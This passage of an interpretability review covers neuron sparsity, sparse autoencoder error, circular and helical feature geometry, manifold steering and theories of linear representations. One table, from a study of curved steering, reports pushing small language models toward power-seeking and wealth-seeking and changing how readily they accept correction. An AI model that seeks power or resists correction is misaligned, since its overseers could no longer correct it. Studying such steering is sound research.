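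Shone and Dunlap also used the output vectors to steer models, with about as much success as trained methods. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### How many neurons does one token need?

A sum over neurons explains little if it has too many terms, even when every neuron has a clear meaning. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model as sparse autoencoders do. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement.

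Predicting ordinary text takes many more neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues kept only the most active neurons on each token and set the rest to zero. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. When they kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts, the loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by just 2.9 percent.

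This result comes from a single model and leaves out an additional expert that processes every token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, counted that expert too, which raised the share of neurons kept from 8 to about 18 percent. The post then measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if the loss may rise by 2.9 percent. For the four families of ordinary models, without experts, it reports:

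| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need more neurons, but these make up a smaller share of the total (21.5 percent in the largest Gemma 3, compared with 37.9 percent in the smallest). For a single token, the largest Gemma 3 needs about 4,600 neurons per layer across its 62 layers.

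These numbers don't contradict Shone and Dunlap, because thousands of neurons could each contribute a little of one clear concept. But they make it doubtful that one can understand a prediction by reading a list of its neurons. A sum of autoencoder features usually has far fewer terms but is only approximate.

### What the sums leave out

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction always misses part of the activation. A larger dictionary should eventually capture this part if it consists of features that the current dictionary is too small to include, but it won't help if the missing part isn't a sum of features at all.

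Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found a way to tell these apart, at least roughly. Suppose an activation h contains a feature with direction v that the autoencoder has not learned, and that a probe vector p can read the feature's strength. The missing part is then

error = (p · h) v

which is a linear function of h. The same is true of a sum of many such features. Engels and colleagues therefore fitted a linear map that predicts the error from the activation. They used 150,000 activations from Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1 for fitting and another 97,000 for testing. These came mainly from the residual stream, so the results don't carry over directly to the neurons inside an MLP layer.

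The map explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder, and typically about half. The explained part can't be just the underestimated strengths described above, because it would then point in nearly the same direction as the activation, and the cosine between them was only about 0.5.

In the middle layers, a larger dictionary with the same number of active features reduced only the predictable part of the error and left the remainder about the same size. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part separately, the one for the remainder left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the predictable part. Its features were also slightly harder to interpret. Leaving out the remainder worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the remainder's size.

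Another of their tests uses vector lengths. Suppose an activation is a sum of orthogonal features, each either absent or present with a fixed strength. If two features have strengths 2 and 3, the squared length is 4 with only the first, 9 with only the second and 13 with both. The squared length is therefore a weighted sum, 2 times the activation's component along the first feature's direction plus 3 times its component along the second's. For whole activations, a linear regression predicted the squared length almost perfectly, which is encouraging for the linear representation hypothesis. The regression did noticeably worse for the remainder.

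The remainder could come from the autoencoder rather than from non-linear features in the model, because the autoencoder applies its own σ, which makes its errors a non-linear function of the activation too. Engels and colleagues tried a better method for choosing the active features and their strengths. It reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but left the remainder almost unchanged. Poor choices by the encoder are therefore unlikely to explain the remainder, but poor dictionary directions still might, because the method kept those directions fixed.

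Small errors can also matter more than they seem to. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's residual stream with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made the model about as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. In a reply, Neel Nanda agreed with the general point but noted that converting performance into computation is difficult because the right curve relating the two is hard to find.

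### Do larger dictionaries find the same features?

If the directions in a dictionary are a model's features, another autoencoder should find them. In earlier work, however, autoencoders trained on the same data with different random starting weights learned partly different features, and a broad feature in a small dictionary often split into narrower ones in a larger dictionary.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that this is compatible with a fixed set of underlying features. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K features and that all combinations of features occur in a rich enough variety. They then prove that any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly must use at least 2K features for some texts. In a second theorem, they show that larger autoencoders should recover more of the underlying features,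 starting with the most common.

As an example of splitting, suppose a model has features for pets, dogs and cats. If the autoencoder has only one direction for them, it learns roughly "pet". With two directions, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no feature is active for all pets. With three, it can learn "pet" again, along with "dog" and "cat".

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 90 million texts. About 70 percent of the directions learned by autoencoders with 4,096 features had a match in every larger autoencoder. Between 26 and 59 percent of directions matched across autoencoders trained on different data. For principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, the share that matched across datasets was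 at most 15 percent and usually close to zero.

They also found features that disappeared and then returned as the dictionaries grew. For one of the models, a feature for the initial letter "a" was active on 96 percent of the examples starting with "ab" in the smallest dictionary, 24 percent in a dictionary of size 2,048, and 95 percent in the largest. The dip went away when they let the smaller autoencoders use as many features per text as the largest ones, so the limit on active features may have caused the splitting.

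Two directions counted as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 45 degrees. This is far closer than chance in thousands of dimensions, but it's a loose standard for calling two directions the same. If the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, the theorem guarantees only on the order of √4,096 = 64 features in a dictionary of size 4,096, whereas almost 3,000 recurred. The match with the theory is encouraging, but something other than the proven mechanism could explain most of the recurrence. Peng and colleagues leave testing the residual streams of language models for later work.

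### How many features fit into d dimensions?

Dictionaries with 131,072 features raise the question of how many a model could hold. As described earlier, Garg and colleagues showed that the answer depends on how the model reads them. Suppose that at most k of m features are active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1. Up to constant factors, the number of dimensions d is then:

| How the features are read | Enough | Necessary |
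|---|---|---|
| Any method | k log(m/k) | not given |
| Weighted sums, with an error below ε | k² log m | (k² / log k) log(m/k) |

The constants in the second row depend on ε.

The argument that k² log m is enough uses random directions. Give every coordinate of every direction the value 1/√d or −1/√d at random, so that each direction has length 1. If no two directions have a dot product above μ in size, the interference from k active features is at most kμ, so the readings are accurate enough if μ = ε/k. The probability that a given pair exceeds μ is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). With fewer than m²/2 pairs, a suitable set of directions exists as long as

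m < exp(dμ²/4)

For 4,096 dimensions, 5 active features and an allowed error of 0.5, μ is 0.1 and the formula gives about 28,000 features. For 8,192 dimensions, it gives about 784 million, because doubling d squares the number. But with 10 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the formula guarantees only 12 features, which is useless because 4,096 orthogonal directions would have no interference.

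The bound is strict because it covers the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. Usually much of it cancels. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions, 100 active features of strength 1 typically cause an error of about √100/√4,096, or 0.16. If occasional mistakes are acceptable, a model can therefore have many more features active than the bound allows.

The more efficient methods of reading features have to search. One of them considers every list of feature strengths that would produce the activation and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. A single MLP layer can't generally do this, since each of its basic neurons only computes a weighted sum and applies σ. Garg and colleagues prove that adding an offset and a function like σ to a weighted sum doesn't significantly increase the number of features it can read, so without further layers of computation,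 the neurons are subject to nearly the same limit as a linear probe.

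## Which features are not single directions?

These capacity estimates assume that each feature has one direction and one strength. The day of the week doesn't fit this assumption. A text can't be more or less Tuesday the way it can be more or less formal. Monday also follows Sunday, so a line from Monday to Sunday would put two neighbouring days at opposite ends.

Some alternatives to a single direction are a bigger problem for the linear representation hypothesis than others. A place's position on a map takes two directions, but two weighted sums of the activations can recover it, and every point in the plane is a possible position. If the days of the week lie on a circle, weighted sums can still recover both coordinates, but only points on the circle represent days. A network could also store information that no weighted sum can recover, which would be a much more serious problem.

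### The geometry of seven days

Suppose the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43). A linear probe can detect any single day. For example, the dot product with (1, 0) is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and negative for the other four, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday.

Steering is harder, because no single vector can be added to move every day forward by one. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), while the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87). Instead, we have to multiply by a matrix that rotates the plane by 51.4 degrees.

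A straight path between two days also leaves the circle. The midpoint is 0.90 from the centre for neighbouring days, but only 0.22 for days three steps apart. The table compares two ways of going halfway from Monday to Thursday. The reading for each day is the dot product with that day's vector.

| Halfway point | Distance from centre | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
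| On the straight path | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| On the circle | 1 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.22 |

The straight path's midpoint still favours Tuesday and Wednesday, but so weakly that other parts of the activation could easily decide the output.

### Finding circles in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that don't break down into simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. A unit circle can't be split this way because its two coordinates are not independent (if the first is 1, the second must be 0), and both are active on most of the circle.

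Engels and colleagues started their search from a sparse autoencoder, whose sparsity penalty tends to make it represent a circle with many similar directions. They therefore grouped the autoencoder's directions by cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the shape of the resulting points. In GPT-2 Small, they found circles for days, months and the years of the 20th century, all in calendar order. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for days and months.

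The three GPT-2 groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a combined score for irreducibility, but Engels and colleagues had already picked them out by eye. The researchers don't know why they found so few other examples they could interpret.

To test whether models use the circles, the researchers wrote 49 questions about days, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 similar questions about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would get.

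They then fitted a linear map from the five main directions of the activations to the named day's point on a circle. They moved this point to a different day's position and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as substituting the whole activation from a question about the other day. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the angle largely determined which day the model answered.

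The plane therefore contains enough information for the model to identify the day in the question, but this doesn't show that the model adds days by rotating the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B doesn't do this. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 by ordinary addition and then converts 14 to February. Its representations of months are circular, but the features it uses for the sum have periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. Both results can be true if the model reads the month from the circle and then does the arithmetic elsewhere.

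### Numbers on a helix

The same periods had turned up in an earlier study of plain addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They approximate the activation at a number a by

h(a) ≈ C [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C holds a fixed vector for each of the nine terms. The first term moves the activation along a line as a grows, and the others move it around circles, so the result is a kind of helix.

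On the circle with period 10, every number's position depends only on its last digit. The number 17 is at 252 degrees and 25 is at 180 degrees. Adding the angles gives 432 degrees, or 72 after a full turn, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 42. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add in this way, which they call the "Clock" algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. The combining step needs a nonlinearity, because

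cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

contains products of the two inputs.

To test the helix, they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activation at that number with the helix's approximation of the activation for the right number. The table shows how much this and other replacements raised the right answer's logit at the best layer. Every replacement except the real activation has eight or nine terms.

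| Task | Helix | Circles only | Main directions of variation | Polynomial | Real activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
| a − 23 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| 1.5 × a | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

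For addition and subtraction, the helix restored most of the effect of the real activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not, and removing the helix's dimensions harmed addition about as much as removing the whole activation. On three of the other tasks, the main directions of variation did better than the helix, so the models' representation of numbers probably has structure beyond the helix.

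The helix shows that a number is not just a position along one line. The helix is still a sum of fixed vectors, so the representation is linear in its features if we count "cosine of a with period 10" as a feature. As with distance and squared distance, whether the representation is linear depends on what we call a feature. The choice here is at least not arbitrary, since the periods 2, 5 and 10 stand out in the activations and suit decimal numbers.

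### Counting characters in a line

As with release dates in Llama-2, a linear probe can succeed even when the representation is curved. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters the current line already has. After the first layer, a linear regression predicts this count with an R² of 0.985. But when they averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95 percent of their variation took six dimensions.

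One advantage of a curve is that later layers can pick out a particular count. If the counts lie on a line, any weighted sum rises or falls steadily along it, so none can be highest at 40. Suppose instead that the count c has the activation (c, c²), which lies on a parabola. The weights (80, −1) then give

80c − c² = 1600 − (c − 40)²

which is highest at exactly 40. Giving each count its own orthogonal direction would achieve the same but would take 150 dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the curve in six dimensions is a good compromise.

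To test the curve, they removed the six-dimensional subspace from one early layer, which had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a more precise test, they took a line with 42 characters, subtracted the average activation for that count and added the average for another. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they changed only the six dimensions.

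The model also uses this geometry in later steps. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current character count so that it lines up with the curve for the line's width at a certain offset. The dot product between the two is then large when a particular number of characters remains. The model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly orthogonal subspaces, where a linear boundary separates cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't.

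Gurnee and colleagues also describe the curve using ten features from a learned dictionary. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and usually two are active at a time. Mixtures of neighbouring features closely reproduce the whole curve. One can therefore describe the count as either one curved feature or ten overlapping directions.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

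A circle drawn through the activations for the seven days of the week also includes the points between them, which may not represent anything. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" shifts the activation toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifts it toward Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size. Gupta and colleagues also gave the model prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation at the day halfway toward a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move outside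 the plane of the days, along the difference between late and early times, shifted the predicted time by up to 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The time of day seems to have its own direction, almost perpendicular to the plane.

Prompts that are uncertain between two days don't produce activations in the gaps between days either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near the line from the centre to one of the two days. When the prompt favoured neither day, the activation was 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre than when the prompt named one day with certainty.

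They also took 49,678 web excerpts that end in the name of a day. The activations for any one day were widely scattered. They then substituted the other six days into each excerpt and subtracted the average of the excerpt's seven activations from each one, which left seven clear clusters. The preceding text therefore shifts the activations for all seven days by roughly the same vector, as expected if features add together.

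These results suggest that the circle could also be described as seven overlapping directions in a plane, with usually one active at a time. This is the same arrangement as the three features that share two dimensions in superposition, and it doesn't require a continuous feature. It doesn't explain why the days are in calendar order, but statistical patterns in the training text could account for that. Days are an easy case because there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous properties such as colour for later work.

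### Steering along a curve

If a feature's values lie on a curve, steering should arguably follow it. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a paper on image generators, gives a general formula. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) trains a function e that finds an activation's position on the curve and a function γ that turns a position back into an activation. Steering by α then means

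h′ = h + γ(e(h) + α) − γ(e(h))

If γ is a straight line with direction w, the added vector is always αw, which is ordinary steering. If γ is a circle, the added vector depends on the starting point, so moving from Monday to Tuesday takes a different vector than moving from Thursday to Friday.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared curved and straight paths through the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model for a day, month, letter or age, such as the day four days after Monday. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's normal output probabilities, which also form a loop for days and months. Their score measures how far the outputs stray from this second curve as they move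 the activation from one answer to another, so lower is better.

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curved path was 2.8 times better on average. Probability moved through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight path. Near the middle of the straight path, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any possible answer, which is consistent with the weak readings near the centre of the circle. In a reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that would produce the normal sequence of outputs. The activations they found followed the curve much more closely than the straight line.

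The curved and straight paths end at the same activation, so the curve is better only at the points in between. The straight vector works just as well for changing Monday to Thursday. The smooth transitions also depend on the layer. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation along the curve at layer 2 instead of layer 28, the output stayed almost constant near each day and then changed abruptly. Layer 28 is close to the output, so some of the smoothness there may come from blending outputs instead of passing through meaningful intermediate days.

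Intermediate values make more sense for quantities such as an average. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steers a model whose predictions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 300, aiming for a mean of 500 with the same spread. Steering in a straight line toward the activations for a mean of 700 produces a mean of 500 along the way, but with a much larger spread. Steering along the curve that the activations form as the mean changes keeps the spread about the same.

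Wurgaft and colleagues' method needs labelled averages and a known order. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) instead learn the geometry from differences between the model's output probabilities. On the same four tasks, their method made the target answer 1.4 to 5.7 times as likely at the end of the path as the better of the two earlier methods did. The outputs along the path were also more natural for days (by a factor of 12) and months (by a factor of 2.4), but less natural for letters and ages.

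It is less clear that curves help with the behaviours people usually want to steer. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) maps activations into a space that includes products of their coordinates, adds a difference of means there, and maps the result back. The first four rows of the table show the largest increase in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points. The other rows show the increase in a judge model's rating out of 100.

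| Behaviour | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Llama-3.2-1B, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Accepting correction | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
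| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

Curved steering was better in 10 of the 16 comparisons and worse in 5, so the paper's claim of a consistent advantage is too strong. The comparisons also used differences of means as the straight vectors, though Wu and colleagues had shown that a better-trained vector of the same form can steer far more effectively.

Raval and colleagues also argue that activation space is curved, because the shortest route between two activations, under a metric they learned from the data, is often longer than a straight line. But their metric lengthens paths through regions without data. If all texts are either French or English, an empty region will separate the two groups of activations even if both languages are perfectly linear features.

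### Storing a sequence by magnitude

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code that no weighted sum can decode. A recurrent network processes a text one token at a time and stores all its memory in a single vector, its state. The researchers trained GRUs, a type of recurrent network, to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them.

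In the smallest networks, each symbol has the same direction wherever it occurs, and its position determines only the size of its contribution. An example with one dimension and two symbols shows the consequences. Let A be 1 and B be −1, and multiply the second symbol by 0.1:

| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| A, A | 1.1 |
| A, B | 0.9 |
| B, A | −0.9 |
| B, B | −1.1 |

The sign of the state gives the first symbol. When the states are sorted in increasing order, their second symbols are B, A, B, A, so no single threshold can separate A from B. The network has to output the first symbol, subtract its contribution, and then read the sign of the remainder, which is 0.1 or −0.1. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion.

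The state is still a sum of vectors, but "A in first place" and "A in second place" are different multiples of the same direction. A smaller multiple doesn't mean less of A, so the assumption that scaling a direction changes the feature's intensity fails here, as it did in Hewitt's experiment with four strengths.

They tested three explanations by trying to change a stored symbol. One assumes that each position has its own linear subspace, and another that each pair of neighbouring positions does. To test these two, they replaced the subspace's contents with those from another sequence. To test the third, the onion code, they subtracted the old symbol's vector and added the new one's, both scaled according to position. The table shows how often the network then repeated the intended sequence.

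| Size of the state | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The two smallest networks are a counterexample to the claim that all features are directions. They repeat at least 95 percent of sequences correctly, so they must store the symbols. The search for subspaces failed in these networks but succeeded in networks of the same size that don't receive their own outputs as input, so the failure isn't just due to a weakness in the method. Linear and MLP probes on the 64-dimensional state couldn't decode the sequence, but a probe that removes one symbol at a time decoded it with 98 percent accuracy.

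The implications for transformers are much less clear. The onion code suits a network that has to recall a sequence in order and can remove each symbol after using it. A transformer's attention layers can retrieve information from earlier tokens, so it has less need to pack a whole sequence into one vector. The onion intervention also worked on the larger GRUs, even though they had linear subspaces for each position, so its success alone can't show which code a network uses.

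Csordás and colleagues suspect that lack of space favours the onion code. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, too many for separate orthogonal directions in 64 dimensions, while the onion code needs only 30 directions. Csordás and colleagues think similar codes could appear in large language models, which also have to fit many features into a comparatively small residual stream, but they haven't tested this.

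## Why would training produce linear representations?

Training can produce a code that no weighted sum can decode, as it did in the small GRUs. If language models mostly store features as directions instead, something must favour directions. Researchers have looked for the cause in the architecture, in the training objective and in gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

### Reading with matrices

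Every part of a transformer that reads the residual stream first multiplies it by a matrix. An MLP neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its input weights, and attention heads and the unembedding also compute weighted sums. If a direction represents French, any of these parts can read it in one step, whereas reading an onion code would take several. Lee and colleagues trace the idea that networks retrieve information in the way that takes the least computation to a 2023 note by Henighan and Olah, and consider it largely speculative.

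The residual stream also makes addition easy, because each layer adds its output to the stream. If one layer writes 2 v_French and another writes v_informal, the stream contains their sum. This doesn't guarantee that the features themselves combine by addition.

The architecture can't be the whole explanation, because GRUs also read their state through matrices, and the smallest ones still learned the onion code.

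### What normalisation does to intensity

Each layer of a transformer reads a normalised copy of the stream. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, gives the basic operation as

norm(x) = x / √var(x)

Doubling x doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the result stays the same. A layer can therefore use a feature's strength relative to the rest of the activation, but not its absolute strength.

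Suppose French has strength a, and the rest of the activation is orthogonal to it and has length 10. If normalisation rescales the whole activation to length 1, the French reading is a / √(a² + 100):

| Strength of French | French reading | Length of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.24 |

The reading is almost proportional to the strength while French makes up a small part of the activation, then levels off. So a feature's intensity can scale its vector exactly in the residual stream but only approximately in the next layer's input. In the last row, French has also reduced everything else to about a quarter of its normal size, which may be one reason strong steering damages a model's writing.

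The one-layer transformer that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on true and false statements used normalisation to adjust how confidently it predicted a second fact, depending on whether the first was true. The truth direction could emerge even when all the training sequences were true.

Golden also shows that freezing a model's normalisation factors, attention weights and gates at their values for one input turns the whole model into a linear map. In models from several families, this map reproduced the final activation with a relative error of about one in a million. But the map is different for every input. For any single nonzero input, some matrix gives the right output, so the close match is not evidence that features have fixed directions.

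### From log odds to parallel offsets

The training objective provides a more precise argument. The log odds of "queen" over "king" are h · (u_queen − u_king), where h is the final activation. Suppose that in every context, the odds of "queen" over "king" equal the odds of "woman" over "man". Then

h · [(u_queen − u_king) − (u_woman − u_man)] = 0

for every h. If the final activations span the whole space, only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them, so the two offsets are equal. If the log odds are merely proportional, the offsets are parallel.

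The same reasoning applies to texts. Suppose that switching a text from English to French changes the log odds between any two tokens by an amount that doesn't depend on the rest of the text. If the switch changes the final activation from h to h′, then for any tokens y and z, (h′ − h) · (u_y − u_z) is the same in every text. If the differences between unembedding vectors span the space, these values determine h′ − h, so the switch adds the same vector in every text.

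This is essentially the argument from word co-occurrence, with whole contexts in place of neighbouring words. Its assumption is strict, and the context "The most powerful piece in chess is the" probably violates it, because it makes "queen" far more likely than "king" but should have little effect on the odds of "woman" over "man".

### The part played by gradient descent

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, tried to do without this assumption. Their simplified model of language has m yes-or-no concepts, and each combination of values corresponds to one token. A context fixes some concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so the next token is "king" or "queen".

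For contexts that leave gender open, "On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models" proves a version of the log-odds argument that covers independent concepts. In contexts that fix gender, the wrong gender has probability zero, so the correct log odds are infinite, and training keeps pushing the scores apart without ever reaching those odds. Many directions would separate the scores this way, and gradient descent determines which one the model ends up with.

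For example, let contexts that fix the gender as female have the activation (1, 2), and those that fix it as male (−1, 2). An offset v = (v₁, v₂) from a male word to its female counterpart should have a large positive dot product with the first and a large negative one with the second. Jiang and colleagues simplify the loss for this to

exp(−v₁ − 2v₂) + exp(−v₁ + 2v₂)

Raising v₁ reduces both terms, and for any v₁ the sum is smallest when v₂ = 0. Training therefore increases v₁ without limit and brings v₂ toward zero. If the offset from "king" to "queen" starts at (1, 1) and the offset from "man" to "woman" starts at (1, −1), they are orthogonal at first but become parallel.

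If training also adjusts the contexts' activations, the difference between the female and male contexts converges on the same direction as the word offsets. The direction for reading gender would then be the same as the direction for changing it. The proof assumes that all the vectors start out orthogonal and equal in length.

These proofs cover only the case of two contexts that each fix a single concept, with training that never ends. Jiang and colleagues also simulated a fuller version with 3 to 7 concepts that influenced each other at random, so the log-odds assumption generally failed. The average cosine between offsets for the same concept was still at least 0.97 for both tokens and contexts. However, each model had only as many dimensions as concepts. With 7 concepts, 128 token vectors had to fit into 7 dimensions, which may have favoured an additive solution. The linear structure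 also held reasonably well with fewer dimensions, incomplete sets of contexts and another training algorithm.

The evidence from a real model is weaker. Jiang and colleagues took the same sentences in two languages, averaged the differences between their final activations in LLaMA-2-7B, and compared the result with unembedding offsets for 27 concepts. As predicted, the French–Spanish sentence difference was most similar to the offsets between languages, but the cosines were no higher than about 0.35. Although that is far above chance in 4,096 dimensions, the simulations produced much higher values.

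### Directions as confidence

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, derive a different formula for the final activation. They allow concepts with more than two values and don't require that the text reveals every concept. If cᵢ is one combination of concept values and x is the text so far, their result is

h ≈ A [log P(cᵢ | x)] + b

where the brackets hold a list with one entry per combination, and A and b are fixed. For a single yes-or-no concept with probability p, this reduces to

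h ≈ b + a log [p / (1 − p)]

with a fixed vector a. The activation moves along a line as the evidence for the concept grows. For probabilities of 50, 90 and 99 percent, the coefficient of a is 0, 2.2 and 4.6. On this account, a longer vector along the direction for French means greater certainty that French is appropriate, not text that is more French. It would also explain why logistic regression suits these activations, since it assumes that the log odds are a weighted sum.

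Liu and colleagues report that experiments on Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models agree with the theory. But they have to assume that the probabilities of the concept combinations differ very little between tokens, at least for the tokens used in the proof. The matrix A is built from these differences, so it isn't obvious how well the approximation separates concepts when the differences are tiny.

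### How the offsets align during training

Proofs about the end of training can't explain why real offsets are only partly parallel. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) follows two concepts, shape and colour, throughout training. It measures the cosine between the offset from circle to square for red objects and the same offset for blue ones. The cosine is 1 if the vectors for shape and colour add, and lower if some combinations have an extra vector, like the one for informal French.

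For a simple network without nonlinearities, and with an output layer that is always optimal, they find an exact solution. The final cosine is

(1 − √(ν_in ν_out)) / (1 + √(ν_in ν_out))

where ν is the variance due to the combination of shape and colour, divided by the variance due to shape alone. They calculate it for the inputs (ν_in) and for the targets the network has to predict (ν_out). If either is zero, the offsets end up exactly parallel. If they are 1 and 0.04, the final cosine is 0.67. When initial weights are small, the cosine can come close to 1 and stay there for a long time before it falls to its final value.

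Yang and colleagues also prove that, in very wide networks, two common types of nonlinearity either leave this cosine unchanged or bring it closer to zero. To test this in Gemma 4 E2B, they removed the nonlinearity from the MLP just before the point where they read the activations. Offsets between languages became more parallel for all 18 language pairs, and linear probes generalised about one percentage point better on average. However, these results come from altered activations that the normal model never computes.

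### Do equal predictions imply equal geometry?

If two models have identical next-token probabilities, the dot products h · (u_y − u_z) must also be identical. With enough different tokens, these dot products determine each model's activation, so one model's final activations are a matrix times the other's. Multiplying by an invertible matrix keeps parallel offsets parallel, and a linear probe still works after a matching change to its weights. *All or None* therefore concludes that such properties hold in all models with the same predictions or in none.

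The result helps explain why linear properties recur across models, but not why they exist, since the proof is equally consistent with all of the models having them and with none having them. It also requires that the activations and the token differences span the whole space. If they don't, the parts of an activation that never affect a token's score can take any shape, and parallel offsets need to stay parallel only in the remaining part. *All or None* points out that researchers still see parallel offsets in plots of the main directions of variation, where large distortions would be visible. Something other than the predictions, such as the training algorithm, probably keeps the distortions small.

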